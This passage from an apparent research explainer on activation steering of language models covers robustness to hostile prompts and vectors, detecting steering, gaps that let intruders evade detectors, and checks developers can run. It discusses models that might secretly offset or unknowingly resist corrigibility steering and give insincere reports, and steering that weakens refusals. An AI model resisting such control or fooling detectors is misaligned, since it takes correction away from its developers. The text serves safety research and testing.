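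MANCELLE-3B's built-in control held up well against hostile prompts. When another model searched for text that would make the steered model drop a concept, MANCELLE-3B kept about 90% of its steering effect. Two ordinary models of similar size, steered by instructions in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. But vectors added to the residual stream weakened the built-in control about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. A model would also have to use its internal activations to compensate for its control signal, so keeping the signal in a separate channel may do little to prevent that.

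Castillo and colleagues don't report whether the model can tell when someone else sets its features. The model receives a control signal throughout pretraining, so the signal alone wouldn't be unusual. But it also learns to predict the features of the next passage, and uses those predictions when nobody steers it, so it could in principle compare its predictions with the features it receives.

### Detection as a safeguard

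Detecting steering could also help developers. If an intruder added a vector that weakens refusals, a model trained to detect steering could raise an alarm.

If tampering is rare, most alarms would be false, so a single alarm would mean little. The detector would be more useful if the intruder had altered every conversation, because the developer could repeat the test. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the developer could ask the model 100 times and expect about 95 alarms, compared with about one if nobody had tampered with it.

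Existing detectors also have gaps that an intruder could use. They miss vectors unlike those in their training, and they can fail at other layers. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections a quarter of the way up the network, it reported an injection in every unsteered trial. If the developer also steers the model, the detector has to distinguish the developer's vector from the intruder's. The trained Qwen model still complied with more harmful requests when steered, so detection helps only if something outside the model responds to it. A developer who controls the servers could compare the model's activations with those of a trusted copy, which doesn't depend on the model's report.

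### Steering that a model accepts

A model that detects steering might want it to succeed. A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares such a model to a person who takes medication for attention deficit disorder, and suggests that a model might steer itself if it didn't trust itself to get the same result otherwise. A model that wanted a corrigibility vector to work would have no motive to resist it secretly.

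It is hard to find out whether a model really accepts being steered. A vector that makes a model agree to correction will probably also make it agree to steering, so the developer should ask the unsteered model. Its answer may still be insincere, or differ from how it would act. A willing model could also resist without knowing it because, as the post's author points out, a model might be unaware of its own recovery mechanisms.

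The commenter also thinks steering a model without its consent is ethically fraught, as drugging a person without their consent would be. The author replies that developers should steer anyway if safety depends on it, and make amends later if models turn out to have been harmed. The commenter accepts this for extreme cases but thinks inconsiderate steering could damage cooperation between a model and its developer.

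### Checks a developer can run

Most of these risks would leave some trace that a developer can look for before relying on a vector.

- Compare steered and unsteered behaviour on the same prompts at several strengths, with enough prompts to see a weak effect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an acceptance rate of 57% from one of 63%, a developer needs about 1,000 prompts in each condition.
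- Include tasks in which the model actually has to stop or give up access, as well as questions about whether it would.
- Use random vectors to measure the effect of disturbance, and unrelated concept vectors to measure the effect of detection.
- Ask steered and unsteered copies whether they notice anything, and look for a signal in the middle and late layers in case the answers don't show it.
- Measure how much of the vector's effect survives in later layers, both in tests and in real use. If much less survives in real use on similar prompts, the model may be offsetting the vector selectively. A separately trained detector may be better for this than the steering vector itself. Bajwa and Poesio found that different methods gave the best directions for detecting and for steering deception, for example.
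- Test refusal of harmful requests with several benchmarks and kinds of attack, and look at the worst result as well as the average. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the success rate of the most effective attack from 4.7% to 51.2%, while the average rose only to 12.5%.
- Look for side effects on behaviours that seem unrelated. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering toward one can strengthen another even when steering toward the second weakens the first. It also offers a way to predict such effects before deployment, which could help a developer decide what to test.
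- Repeat the checks after every round of training, with the vector present and with it removed.
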